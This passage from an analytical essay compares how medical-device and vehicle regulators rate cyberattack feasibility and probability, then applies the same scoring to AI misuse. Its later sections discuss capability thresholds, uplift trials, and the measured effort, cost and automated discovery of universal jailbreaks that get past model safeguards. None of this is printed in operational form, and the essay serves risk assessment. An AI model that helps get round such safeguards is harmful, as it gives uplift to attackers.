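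An authority could check a vehicle against such targets more easily than against a company's general tolerance for risk. But the targets use the same feasibility ratings, so analysts who disagree about the window of opportunity will also disagree about whether a component has met its target. And if manufacturers choose their own targets, they can choose lenient ones. The scheme would make approvals more uniform only if authorities also agreed on which target a given harm requires.

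### The same mistakes under both regimes

Suppose the example pump and a car's control unit contain the same chip, which holds a key shared by every device of the same model. The supplier says the chip resists physical attacks. Both manufacturers believe the supplier and rate the key as hard to extract, but nobody has tested the chip, and a hobbyist could read the key within a week.

An FDA reviewer would have a good chance of noticing that the penetration testers had left out the chip, and could hold up the application until the manufacturer dealt with it. If the testers had attacked the chip for three days and failed, the reviewer would have much less to object to. The FDA's guidance relies on tests that the manufacturer runs or pays for, so the reviewer would probably never see an independent test of the pump.

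The vehicle authority could fault the carmaker for accepting the supplier's claim without checking it. It could also test the chip by attacking it, which might expose the error even if the documents were flawless. But a very low rating gives this attack a low priority for testing, and the Italian timetable allows only two days for all the tests.

The vehicle authority has a clearer advantage when the documents describe a secure design but the product doesn't match it. If the design calls for a locked debug port but the factory leaves it open, an inspector with a sample vehicle can find out in minutes. The FDA reviewer would depend on the manufacturer's testers having examined a production unit.

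A rating that was once correct can become outdated. A vehicle manufacturer has to report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority can demand improvements. If the response is inadequate, UNECE rules allow it to withdraw the management certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose its type approvals. In Italy, the ministry also expects a new risk assessment when the threat changes, which presumably includes the spread of capable AI models.

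The FDA fully reviews a device again when the company applies to change it. Hazelett said in the FDA's webinar that the company should then submit all the recommended documents and repeat the tests, even if the product has been on the market for 15 years. If the pump's maker never applies for a change, no reviewer will recheck its original ratings through this process. The company still has to monitor and patch vulnerabilities, but it decides for itself whether a "low" rating from ten years ago is still correct.

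## Is it right to leave out the probability of an attack?

FDA reviewers object when a device maker rates likelihood instead of exploitability. The reasoning in the FDA's 2026 guidance has four steps:

1. Cybersecurity failures can be deliberate.
2. Historical data and models therefore do not predict them.
3. Nobody can therefore give the probability of an incident.
4. Manufacturers should therefore rate exploitability instead.

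Attacks are deliberate, but that alone doesn't make their probability impossible to estimate. Car theft is deliberate too, yet insurers price it from past claims, because many thieves acting separately produce fairly steady totals. False commands to a medical pump are hard to predict because there are hardly any past cases and a single publication could change the number of attackers overnight. The FDA also relies on past attacks when it treats vulnerabilities more strictly if they are in CISA's catalogue of those already exploited, which makes sense only if past attacks help predict future ones.

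The third step goes too far. Without data, a probability is very uncertain, but an engineer who can't tell whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 may still be sure that it is below 1 in 10. Sometimes that is enough to make a decision. The fourth step has a gap, because exploitability measures something other than the probability of an attack. The FDA's recommendation is still better than the FDA's argument for it, at least for new products that nobody has attacked yet.

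### Attempt, success and harm

The probability that an attack harms someone is the product of three chances:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(harm | success)

The vertical bar means "given". For the example pump, P(attempt) is the chance that someone decides to attack the hospital. Success means getting onto the network, finding the pumps and raising the rate, and harm means the overdose injures the patient before the staff notice. In ISO 14971, the product of the first two factors is called P1, and the last factor is called P2.

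Exploitability mainly concerns an attack's chance of success, but the two differ because the chance also depends on who is attacking. An attack that takes an expert a month has one exploitability rating, even though a beginner will almost always fail at it and an intelligence service may almost always succeed. Severity also differs from the chance of harm, since a manufacturer usually rates the worst injury and not how often a successful attack would cause it.

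The probability of an attempt still influences the rating a little, because CVSS gives network attacks a high weight. People are also more likely to attempt an attack they expect to succeed, so a protective measure can reduce both the probability of an attempt and the probability that it succeeds. If authentication cut each by a factor of 10, it would cut the probability of harm by a factor of 100. But people will rarely attempt even an easy attack if they have no reason to.

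### Two attacks with the same rating

Suppose an intruder on the hospital network could abuse the unprotected pumps in two ways. One is to lock all of them and demand a ransom. The other is to secretly raise one patient's dose. Both take the same access and skill, and both could kill, so the manufacturer rates both as high exploitability with catastrophic severity. The figures below, for one hospital in one year, are invented:

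| | Locking the pumps for ransom | Secretly raising a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Chance of success, given an attempt | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of a death, given success | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| **Chance of a death** | **1 in 2,000** | **1 in 200,000** |

The dose attack is more lethal when it succeeds, but the ransom attack is 100 times as likely to kill someone, because many criminals want money and few want to poison a stranger. The rating does not show this difference, so it does not help a manufacturer that has time to fix only one of the two before the next release.

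Leaving out the probability of an attempt has the same effect as setting it to 1, so for a single attack the manufacturer may overstate the risk but cannot understate it. This is the cautious choice when the manufacturer is deciding whether to fix one weakness and the fix is cheap. It also suits products with long lives. A company that accepted the risk of the dose attack because of the 1-in-50,000 figure would have to notice when the figure changed and then repair thousands of pumps already in hospitals.

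Ignoring attempts is not cautious if there may be a great many of them. Take a weakness that the company rates low because an attempt succeeds only once in 1,000 tries. If attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Attackers who automate their attempts can reach that number quickly.

It is not cautious either when the protection can do harm. A login that blocks false commands may also delay a nurse. A hospital with 1,000 pumps, each running one infusion a day, gives 365,000 infusions a year. If the delay kills a patient once in 10 million infusions, the login costs about 0.037 lives a year. By the figures in the table, each attempt at the dose attack kills with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Counting only that attack, the login saves more lives than it costs if the hospital would otherwise face more than

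0.037 / 0.25 ≈ 0.15 attempts a year

or about one every seven years. If the attacker could do the same to 100 patients at once, one attempt every 700 years or so would be enough to justify the login.

A manufacturer can use such a threshold without knowing the probability of an attempt. It only has to judge whether attempts are more or less frequent than the threshold, and many experts would be willing to make that judgment for a threshold of one attempt in 700 years. An exploitability rating cannot settle the question because it does not measure how often the login would be needed.

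### The debate on terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued about attack probabilities for much longer. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review it. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to take up the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated.

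A better assessment could avoid the mistakes and excessive detail found in this one. The objection about behaviour applies more generally, because terrorists can observe defences and change their plans.

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defend the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Their main argument is that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, so there is "no fundamental difference" between estimating them for terrorists and for machines (quoted in Brown and Cox, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, 2011). They calculate risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They also suggest that experts compare the probabilities of attacks by their technical difficulty, which comes close to using exploitability in place of the probability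 of an attempt.

Brown and Cox reply that attackers may see the results of the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, based on how difficult each one is. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacker therefore picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker might try whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true.

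This is a problem for exploitability ratings only if a company reads them as predictions of what attackers will do. Publishing a "high" rating for the example pump may attract attackers, but it doesn't make the false command easier to send, except through what it reveals about the weakness.

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the whole problem, because attackers can do research of their own. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose attack A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or attack B, with 60 percent. Either would kill a million people. The defender can afford to cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. An analyst who predicts that the attacker will choose B would put all the money there. But if the attacker can test B beforehand and finds that it won't work, the attacker will switch to A. The expected deaths,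 worked out from Brown and Cox's figures, are:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only against B | Split the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can split the defences, which is the option with the least bad worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision. A mechanical limit on the example pump's flow would be a robust choice, because it works against attackers the manufacturer has not thought of.

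A low chance of an attempt can go together with a high risk. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can find out nothing always attacks and succeeds 60 percent of the time. An attacker who can test both attacks strikes only 72 percent of the time but always succeeds, so more attacks succeed even though fewer are attempted. Contrary to these figures, Brown and Cox describe this second situation, shown in the last row, as the one with the lowest risk, because an attacker who learns that neither attack will work does not attack.

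Brown and Cox use probabilities of success throughout this example, and they accept that a defender could model what the attacker might learn. They reject a single estimate of the attacker's choice that uses only the defender's information. Their argument supports the FDA's doubts about predicting attacks, but not its claim that nobody can quantify the probability of an attack.

They also show how past success rates can mislead. In this example, the attackers are either elite or ordinary:

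| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier than attack A for both groups of attackers. A looks about four times as easy in the totals only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who relied on the totals would strengthen the wrong defence. This is a good argument for rating an attack's difficulty for a specified attacker, as Breier and Hou do, instead of counting past successes.

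### Can experts estimate the chance of an attempt?

Ezell's side suggested that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating probabilities. Brown and Cox later replied that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. An extortionist who has found an unpublished flaw in a pump has such knowledge.

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen also defend expert estimates. They argue in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that training can teach security experts to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that the events they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. Brown and Cox are sceptical, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. But this doesn't show that trained security experts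 would do as badly.

Experts need feedback to calibrate their probability estimates, and they get little of it for some attacks on medical devices. A hospital's security team often sees phishing and attempted break-ins, so it can compare its forecasts with what happens, but it may never see anyone tamper with a dose. A team that is well calibrated on ransomware could still be wrong by a factor of 100 about malicious overdoses, and nobody would find out. Expert estimates are therefore more useful for a ransom attack on drug pumps than for an attack that changes the dose. Even a rough estimate for the ransom attack would help a manufacturer decide which of the two to fix.

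### Daily probabilities for known vulnerabilities

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the main counterexample to the claim that historical data cannot quantify likelihood. Every day, it estimates the probability, for each published vulnerability, that security sensors will detect someone exploiting it in the next 30 days.

Security companies supply the evidence from sensors on their customers' networks and computers. Empirical Security, which develops the system, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that this evidence covers about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month. The first version used 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. From the second version on, the developers have used machine learning to find which features of a vulnerability go with exploitation, such as whether an attacker can use it remotely or run code with it, and whether exploit code is public.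 The third version used about 1,500 variables.

The model does not use a vulnerability's own history of exploitation as an input. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) reprints the explanation from FIRST, which publishes the scores. When the developers tried including this history, the model gave low scores to every vulnerability that nobody had yet seen exploited, so it could no longer predict new attacks. FIRST therefore tells users to let evidence of exploitation override the score.

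The current, fifth version came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1. The developers also adjusted the probabilities to match observed frequencies more closely, which matters to anyone who wants to multiply them by another quantity.

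Using EPSS instead of CVSS can greatly reduce the number of fixes needed. A company that fixed every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix about half of all published vulnerabilities, and attackers exploit only about 6 percent of that half in the following month. With the fourth version of EPSS, the company could catch about as many of the exploited vulnerabilities (three in four) by fixing 6 percent of all those published, and 47 percent of its fixes would be for vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit.

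These are the developers' own measurements, and the company sells support for EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test of the fourth version. They took the scores from 30 days after each vulnerability's publication, left out those already in CISA's catalogue, and checked which of the others CISA added in the following 180 days. Among vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025, the top 5 percent by EPSS included 16 of the 40 later additions. The top 5 percent by CVSS included 5, and a random 5 percent would have included about 2. For the first quarter of 2026, the top 5 percent by EPSS included 3 of 11 and the top 5 percent by CVSS included 4, too few to show which is better.

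EPSS thus does much better than chance, but it missed more than half of the additions in both periods. So many vulnerabilities had the same CVSS score of 9.8 that Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list by publication date. A score that leaves out the probability of an attack may be too coarse to set priorities.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski et al., 2025) is more critical. It reports that fewer than 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue had scored above 0.5 on EPSS before CISA listed them. Accurate probabilities could still produce that result. If 10,000 vulnerabilities each have a 1 percent chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 100 of them, and none will have scored above 0.5. It is more serious that 22 percent of the catalogue had no score at all before CISA listed them, because EPSS gave no warning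 of those vulnerabilities.

### Why EPSS may not help before a device is sold

EPSS counts attempts, so a sensor that detects someone trying to exploit a vulnerability provides evidence of exploitation even if the target has already been patched. EPSS therefore estimates something close to the probability of an attack, which exploitability leaves out. A manufacturer could in principle use both, although the EPSS estimate is not specific to any particular hospital.

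EPSS also covers only vulnerabilities published in the CVE list. Jonathan Spring, the critic of CVSS, pointed out in a 2022 CERT/CC article that this makes EPSS of little use to software suppliers, who mostly deal with flaws before publication. While the example pump is still in development, its missing authentication has no CVE entry, public exploit code or online discussion, so most of the evidence EPSS relies on does not exist yet.

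Even after a vulnerability is published, the sensors may be in the wrong places to detect attacks on it. The second version of EPSS used data from customers of two security companies. Spring, writing about that version, guessed that most of these customers were ordinary offices and advised against relying on EPSS to protect operational networks in healthcare or manufacturing. EPSS gave low scores to some flaws in connected devices that attackers were known to be exploiting. Only about 10 percent of listed vulnerabilities had a detection rule that could have registered an attack. The developers have since added malware reports and detections on individual computers, but a hospital still can't assume that the sensors would detect an attack on a bedside pump.

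Probability scores can also change quickly. One vulnerability that Martinuz and Ceravolo examined scored 3.5 percent a week after publication and 64 percent three weeks later. CISA listed it within three months of publication. A device maker needs a rating that stays valid for much longer than a few months.

To estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a new flaw, a manufacturer might use the history of similar ones. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Cardoso Galhardo, 2024) estimates the probability that attackers exploit a given type of weakness in any 30-day period. It covers 130 common types and finds that attackers were not constantly exploiting 92 percent of them. A manufacturer could start from these estimates, but they would be crude, because they would treat a flaw in an infusion pump like the same type of flaw in a web server.

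The FDA's claim that nobody can quantify the likelihood of an attack holds fairly well for a pump's own code before sale, but it is wrong for many of the commercial and open-source components inside the pump, whose known vulnerabilities have public entries and daily probabilities of exploitation. A manufacturer could use those probabilities to decide which component to update first, and still rate exploitability to decide whether the finished pump is safe enough.

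### Estimating whether attackers have already exploited a vulnerability

The FDA's stricter rule for known exploited vulnerabilities depends on a catalogue that may be incomplete. In May 2025, NIST published Mell and Spring's proposal for estimating what is missing. Their metric, called LEV (for "likely exploited vulnerabilities"), is the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a given vulnerability. It combines the vulnerability's past EPSS scores:

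LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period, reduced in proportion if the last period is shorter. Each bracket is the chance that nobody observed exploitation in that period, so the product is the chance that nobody observed it in any period. The result is a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

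Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in a plugin for WordPress, the website software. Over 20 periods its EPSS score was mostly around 0.05 and never rose above 0.16, but its LEV was 0.70. An attack that is unlikely in any one month can be more likely than not over two years. The same arithmetic applies to a pump that stays in use for ten years, which is another reason not to accept a weakness just because an attack this month is unlikely.

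Mell and Spring calculated that attackers had exploited about 1,006 of the 66,125 vulnerabilities published from March 2023 to January 2025, or 1.5 percent. In December 2024, CISA's catalogue covered about 0.5 percent of all published vulnerabilities. The two figures cover different periods, and part of the gap is deliberate because CISA lists only vulnerabilities that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. But several hundred vulnerabilities had a LEV close to 1, and many of these were missing from the lists that Mell and Spring checked.

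A device maker could treat a component with a very high LEV much like one in CISA's catalogue, at least until it has looked for evidence of attacks. But it could not use a lower LEV to rule out attacks on other components. Even a list of every vulnerability with a LEV above 0.1 would include no more than 60 percent of the catalogue, because so many vulnerabilities have a small chance of exploitation that some of them are inevitably attacked.

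Nobody knows how accurate LEV is. Mell and Spring say the public data needed to test it do not exist, and they asked companies to provide some. Small errors in EPSS scores can also accumulate. If EPSS gives a vulnerability a 5 percent chance of exploitation in each of 20 periods, the LEV formula yields 64 percent. If the true chance was 2 percent each time, the result should have been 33 percent.

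### Why risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order

Brown and Cox also criticise DHS for requiring risk matrices that plot threat against consequence in grant applications. Cox had explained the flaws of such matrices in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which assumes that every risk has a true size, its probability times its severity, and that a matrix divides the probability and severity scales into bands.

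A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. This can happen when two neighbouring cells share a probability band and the cell with the higher severity has the higher rating. A risk just below the severity boundary and at the top of the probability band has almost the same severity as one just above the boundary and at the bottom of the band, but it is more probable. It is therefore the larger risk, yet it gets the lower rating. The same error is possible wherever two neighbouring cells have different ratings. At best, a matrix can ensure that every risk with its highest rating is larger than every risk with its lowest, and only if cells with those two ratings never share an edge.

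A risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than chance. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, each scale is split at 0.5 into a lower and an upper band, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with 0.375 on each scale has a size (probability times severity) of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low because both values are in the lower band. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has a size of 0.065, but the matrix rates it medium because one value is in the upper band. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one.

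The proof also applies to a matrix that uses exploitability instead of probability, if each exploitability band stands for a range of chances that an attempt succeeds. The true size of a risk is then the expected harm per attempt. The FDA asks for only two ratings, controlled and uncontrolled, so in any matrix that uses both, a cell with the lowest rating must share an edge with a cell with the highest.

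The invented matrix for the example pump rates the risk from a medium-exploitability attack as controlled if the harm is minor and uncontrolled if it is serious. If medium means a 10 to 50 percent chance of success, an attack with a 50 percent chance of causing an injury almost serious enough to need a doctor is controlled. An attack with a 10 percent chance of causing an injury just serious enough to need one is uncontrolled, although its expected harm is only about a fifth as large. The vehicle standard's example matrix gives risks different values, such as 1 and 5, but a company that acts on every risk of 3 or more still sorts them into only two groups.

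Cox's worst case, in which a matrix does worse than chance, arises when more harmful attacks tend to be harder to carry out. This may be common in practice, because manufacturers tend to put the strongest protection on the most dangerous functions.

If a company's exploitability ratings only rank attacks by difficulty and do not stand for any number, Cox's proof does not apply, because there is no true size of the risk to compare the ratings with. But then the company also cannot show that its matrix puts risks in the right order.

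A company could reduce the errors that Cox describes by using narrower bands. But however many bands it used, it would still put the ransom attack and the dose attack in the same cell, because neither axis of the matrix measures how many people would attempt each attack.

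## What the ratings offer for judging AI misuse

The developer of a general-purpose AI model faces the same problem as the pump maker: some users will want to do harm, and nobody knows how many. The problem is harder for the AI developer because a model can help with far more tasks than a pump can. Like the FDA, the leading developers mostly judge what an attacker could do with the product and say little about how many people will try.

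### Thresholds in place of probabilities

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. The policies all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. It crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists in a well-funded team. Anthropic thinks the developer of a model past the known-weapons threshold should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not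 become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe with it. That claim is about likelihood but includes no number, so two assessors could disagree about whether a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 is significant.

In its notes on the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic said that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk". Anthropic's report from that month rates its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in words, as "very low but not negligible", though some of the reasoning behind the rating is numerical.

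OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks capabilities, in three areas that include cybersecurity. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description does not depend on who would want to use the model for an attack.

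Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version adds "Tracked Capability Levels" below the critical ones so that assessment starts earlier. The previous version, from September 2025, defined the critical level for cyberattacks as enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability times harm, so strictly speaking, applying that definition requires some idea of how many people would attack and how often they would succeed.

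The European Union asks more openly for estimates of likelihood. Developers can use its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the safety and security chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, though they may do so in words such as "unlikely". They must also define risk tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the "systemic" risks covered by the Act.

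NIST's guidance, the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), emphasises marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the practices as voluntary.

| Document | Main measure | How likelihood comes in |
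|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, defined by whom the model helps | "Significantly more likely", in words |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds | Indirectly, through what the model makes possible |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels, defined by uplift | Through "expected harm" in the 2025 version |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers based on capabilities | An estimate in numbers or words |
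| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Uplift over existing tools | Through the added risk |

The effort an attack takes comes in mainly through descriptions of the attacker, such as Anthropic's undergraduate or its team with millions of dollars.

Capability thresholds go out of date for the same reasons as feasibility ratings. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that people keep finding new vulnerabilities and patching old ones, and that an advanced capability may later become ordinary defensive practice.

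### What an uplift trial measures

Anthropic's February report includes a controlled trial of uplift, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection was 2.8 times.

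A 2.8-fold uplift would have required a score of 70 percent. Anthropic gives the 63 percent score a margin of 13 points either way, so 70 percent is within the margin even if the control group's score was exact. Anthropic gave the model the stronger protection anyway, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it.

The 63 percent is a grade for a plan, and every plan contained critical failures. A grade 2.5 times as high doesn't make a plan 2.5 times as likely to work. If success requires every step to be right, both groups might have had almost no chance, or the better plans might have needed only one correction to work. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how skilled real attackers are, that experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and that its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

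### The five factors as questions about a model

Attack potential would split the result of such a trial into parts. Its five factors correspond to questions that AI assessors already ask, though seldom together:

| Factor | Question about a car or pump | Question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long does the attack take? | How much time does the model save? |
| Expertise | How skilled must the attacker be? | Can a beginner now do a specialist's work? |
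| Knowledge of the target | Does the attacker need restricted documents? | Does the model provide more than a web search? |
| Window of opportunity | How long can the attacker reach the target? | How long can the attacker also keep using the model? |
| Equipment | Which tools does the attack need? | What does it need that no model can supply? |

Anthropic in effect used the last question to decide what to study. Its February report covers chemical and biological weapons but not radiological and nuclear ones, because knowledge does more to speed up developing the first two, while access to materials limits the others.

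In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat investigators use a different list, measuring uplift by speed, scale and depth. They describe a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. On Annex G's scale, the expertise required may have fallen from "multiple experts" (8 points) to something like "proficient" (3). But the investigators chose the most notable cases, and nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without AI, so the cases can't show how large the uplift usually is.

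Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar logic to whole attacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, derived seven typical attack chains and looked for the stages where AI could most reduce the effort and resources an attacker needs. A model could change who is able to attack if it makes the most demanding stage easy, but it changes little if it only speeds up a stage that was already easy.

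Dantas and colleagues score an attack path by its most demanding steps, which leads to the same conclusion. In their headlamp example, two steps need an expert. If a model let a proficient attacker do only one of them, the path would still score 6 points for expertise. The score would fall only if the model helped with both. A developer that tests a model on single tasks can therefore find large uplift on a task that was not the obstacle to the attack.

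### The effort of getting past a safeguard

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these protections, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. Finding a jailbreak is part of the attack, so the score should include the effort it takes.

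Several testers have measured this effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI expresses it as a cost, which ranged from $58 to more than $14,000 depending on the model. These figures are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert tester found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

The UK's AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Annex G would give both jailbreaks 0 points for time because each took less than a day, so the ratings would not show the 40-fold improvement. The smart-card scale would at least rate them differently, because it has a separate level for less than an hour.

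A cost in dollars is easier to compare with an attacker's motive. As in the excavator example, it matters what the attacker can afford. A cost of $14,000 would stop a prankster but not a fraud ring that expects to steal ten times as much. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and watches for signs that criminals value one at more than that.

Attacks may also come to require less effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers. In October 2026 the company judged that it had met its goal of matching or beating the outside testers' combined efforts. If attackers automate the same work, measurements based on human testers will overstate the effort a bypass requires.

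The protection a safeguard gives also depends on how long the attacker needs help. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. An attacker who needed guidance on 60 separate days would then have a working jailbreak on at most 6 to 12 of them, while one who could get everything in a single session would only have to wait about a week. Anthropic expects that biological weapons would require weeks or months of help, but says it can't be confident. By February it knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately.

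### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modelled on CVSS, but the arithmetic is closer to attack potential because the assessor adds up points. There are four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools?
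- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The total determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In two of the worked examples, given by SecurityBrief UK, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while one that produces an attack found in ordinary tutorials rates CJS-0.

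Anthropic's scoring stops at CJS-0 if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use. This avoids a weakness of Annex G, which has no such cut-off, even for an attack that hardly anyone has the opportunity to carry out. Assessors can raise a CJS level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

The level depends on when the jailbreak happens. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a lot. The same output today would gain them nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

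That baseline moves with the available tools, whereas Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses a fixed one. Anthropic suggests comparing a team that has the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline can decide the result. For example, an attack might score 25 points, which is very low feasibility, and five successive models might each make it 2 points easier. Each model's uplift over its predecessor is only 2 points, but the fifth model's uplift over the fixed baseline is 10, which brings the attack to 15 points and medium feasibility. A developer that used only the moving baseline could approve all five models without recording a large change.

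### Impersonation fraud with and without AI

Fraud is a useful case to score because it is common and safe to describe. It mostly falls outside the thresholds for catastrophic harm. The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 also don't cover scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics the cyber classifiers leave out.

In this invented case, a fraudster poses as a foreign supplier and tries to persuade a company's accounts clerk to pay a genuine invoice into the wrong bank account. The fraudster does not speak the clerk's language well. The points come from Annex G, and all the values are illustrative.

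| Factor | Without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI behind safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 (weeks of preparation) | 1 (days) | 4 (weeks, because the model refuses open requests) |
| Expertise | 6 (fluent, and knows how such departments work) | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 (invoice details that only the two firms have) | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (while an invoice is due) | 1 | 1 |
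| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **8** | **11** |
| Feasibility | Medium | High | High |

Uplift is then the fall in the score:

Uplift = score without AI − score with AI

The uplift is 14 − 8 = 6 points without safeguards and 14 − 11 = 3 points with them. The safeguards halve the uplift, but the rating stays at high. In this case they would have to remove all of it to bring the rating back to medium, because 14 is the lowest total in the medium band.

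The fraudster can also choose another model. Suppose that a weaker open-weight model without working safeguards brings the total to 10. A threat gets the rating of its easiest path, so the score is now 10, and it stays there even if the first developer makes its own safeguards perfect. AI as a whole has made the fraud 4 points easier, but the first developer's guarded model adds nothing to what the fraudster could do anyway. Without the safeguards, that model would have made the fraud another 2 points easier.

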